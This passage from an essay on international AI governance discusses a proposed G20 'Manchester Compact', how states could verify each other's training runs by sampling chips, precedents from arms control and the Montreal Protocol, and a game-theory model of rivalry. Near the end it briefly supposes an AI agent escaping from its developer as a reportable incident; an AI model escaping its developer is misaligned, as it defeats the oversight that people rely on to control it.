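Britain proposed a broader agreement on 30 November. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

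| Measure | Rule | Monitor | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | None | None | None |
| Incident channel | No stated duty to report | Each side reports on itself | None |
| Shenzhen understanding | A broad one, by Bessent's account | None | None |
| American export controls | Yes, for sellers of chips | American officials | Yes, for sellers who break the rule |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Broad principles | Independent checks | None announced |

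The Manchester Compact is the only measure in the table that might give several states a common rule and someone to check that they follow it. Its prospects depend heavily on Washington, which had already asked the G20 not to govern AI, as Stan reported. Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation in Shenzhen on the same day that Xi called for cooperation on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The G20 also excludes Taiwan and includes the Netherlands only through the European Union, so two of the places with the most control over chips would have no vote of their own.

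### How one state could check another

Arms control shows the risk of rules that no one monitors. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest secret germ-weapons programme in history. Western governments had suspicions but learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. A pact on AI would be worthless if violations took that long to detect.

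Negotiators did better when they chose promises that each side could check from a distance. In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests but could not agree on inspections for underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year, and the Soviets offered at most three. In 1963 they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where each could detect the other's explosions without entering its territory. Both continued testing underground. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not stop the arms race.

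An AI agreement might involve the same kind of trade-off. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its chips are doing. The two states could agree not to build data centres above a certain size, which would be easy to check but would limit harmless uses too. A limit on training would be more precise, but inspectors would need access to the chips.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally store a record of the model they were training, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. A large training run uses so many chips that the sample can be small. If a secret run occupies 5% of a country's chips, the chance that inspectors miss it after examining n chips is 0.95^n. If they examine 60 chips, the chance of missing it is less than 5%.

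The calculation works only if the inspectors have a complete list of chips. For chips made in Taiwan, the manufacturer's sales records could supply most of the list. China also makes its own chips, and inspectors would have to trust the Chinese government's count or visit the factories. The US government would have to accept similar visits. Both governments would also worry that the records could reveal military work or help the other side copy a model, so the inspectors would need equipment that neither side could secretly alter.

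### Agreements inside agreements

Ostrom's eighth principle, nested organization, applies when a resource is part of a larger system. In the Philippine federation of irrigation societies, each society ran its own canals, and the federation maintained the dam they all used. Irrigation depended on the upkeep of both the dam and the canals. Ostrom warned that rules at one level, without rules at the others, make an incomplete system that may not last.

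The treaty that protects the ozone layer shows how three levels can work together. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy ozone, and each state passed laws to control its own factories. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. A year later, researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

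The treaty set the rule, foreign scientists detected the breach, and the national government dealt with the offenders. Detection still took six years, even though anyone with the right instruments can measure a gas in the air. A secret training run would be harder to detect because it releases nothing that another country could sample.

For AI, the lowest level would be an agreement among developers on tests and pacing. National law would make that agreement binding within each country and cover companies that refused to join. An understanding between states would assure each government that the other was doing the same. As of December 2026, the American developers have an accord without penalties, the United States has no federal law that sets a pace, and the United States and China have agreed mainly to talk.

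If the American developers slowed down and the Chinese ones did not, the Chinese companies would eventually overtake them, provided they can advance the technology without American developers to follow. Well before that, investors would sell their shares in the American companies and generals would warn the president. Congress might then refuse to put the slowdown into law, or repeal the law if it had already passed one. The developers' pact would collapse even though none of its members had cheated.

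An agreement between states could also fail for domestic reasons. If Trump promised Xi that American companies would slow down, he would need a law or the companies' consent to keep that promise. A court that sided with the plaintiffs in *Buist* could forbid the companies to agree. Beijing might see the ruling as an excuse and release its own companies from any limit. In China, a local government might protect a promising company that had broken the rules, as local officials have sometimes protected polluting factories.

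A higher level of governance can damage a lower one even when it is meant to help. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* warns that a global regime is unlikely to last if it undermines the conditions for local cooperation. If Washington and Beijing treated pacing as a military matter, they might classify the findings of evaluators such as METR. Rival companies in the same country could then know less about each other's progress, even as the two governments learned more about each other's.

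### Two governments or six companies

Two governments might seem much easier to bring together than six companies. In laboratory experiments, pairs of sellers kept prices high even without talking, while larger groups rarely did. A government can also order every developer on its territory to comply, including new ones, and no antitrust court can punish it for agreeing with a foreign state. Developers can't legally pay a rival to slow down, but the United States could offer China lower tariffs or relief from some export controls in return.

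On the other hand, either the United States or China can block any agreement between them. Six companies might go ahead without their weakest member, but an agreement between two states ends if one leaves. The two also have no neutral third member to judge disputes or join in penalties.

The value that rival states place on a lead is probably a greater obstacle. A company mainly wants profit, and it can do well while its competitor does well too. A military rival may count the other side's gain as its own loss. The two herders' game from Ostrom's book shows how much this matters. Suppose each state subtracts from its own payoff a fraction w of its rival's. If both hold back, each gets 10 − 10w. A state that cheats alone gets 11 + w, because its rival loses 1, and if both race, each gets nothing. The condition for restraint in the repeated game becomes

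δ^L ≥ (1 + 11w)/(11 + w).

| Weight on the rival's payoff (w) | Longest tolerable detection lag at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22 periods |
| 0.25 | 10 periods |
| 0.5 | 5 periods |
| 0.75 | 2 periods |
| 1 | none |

States that care only about their own results can tolerate very slow monitoring. If they also want their rival to do badly, and give this half as much weight as their own results (w = 0.5), they need to discover cheating more than four times as quickly. Such rivals are also the least willing to admit inspectors. At w = 1, states care only about the gap between their results and their rival's, and no agreement can hold. No government goes quite that far, since it would then be indifferent to a catastrophe that ruined both countries equally.

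The political scientist Duncan Snidal showed in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that concern about relative gains obstructs cooperation most when there are only two states and matters less as their number grows. When there are several states, one that refuses to cooperate with a rival may fall behind others that do. Bringing in Europe, Japan and South Korea could therefore help, even though more governments would have to agree.

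How much the United States and China care about being ahead of each other also depends on the subject. Neither government gains an advantage over the other when a terrorist learns to make a virus or an AI agent escapes from its developer. The two governments could start with such incidents, by agreeing on what counts as one and promising to report it within a fixed number of hours. An agreement to slow development of the most capable models would be much harder, because both governments regard those models as a source of military power.
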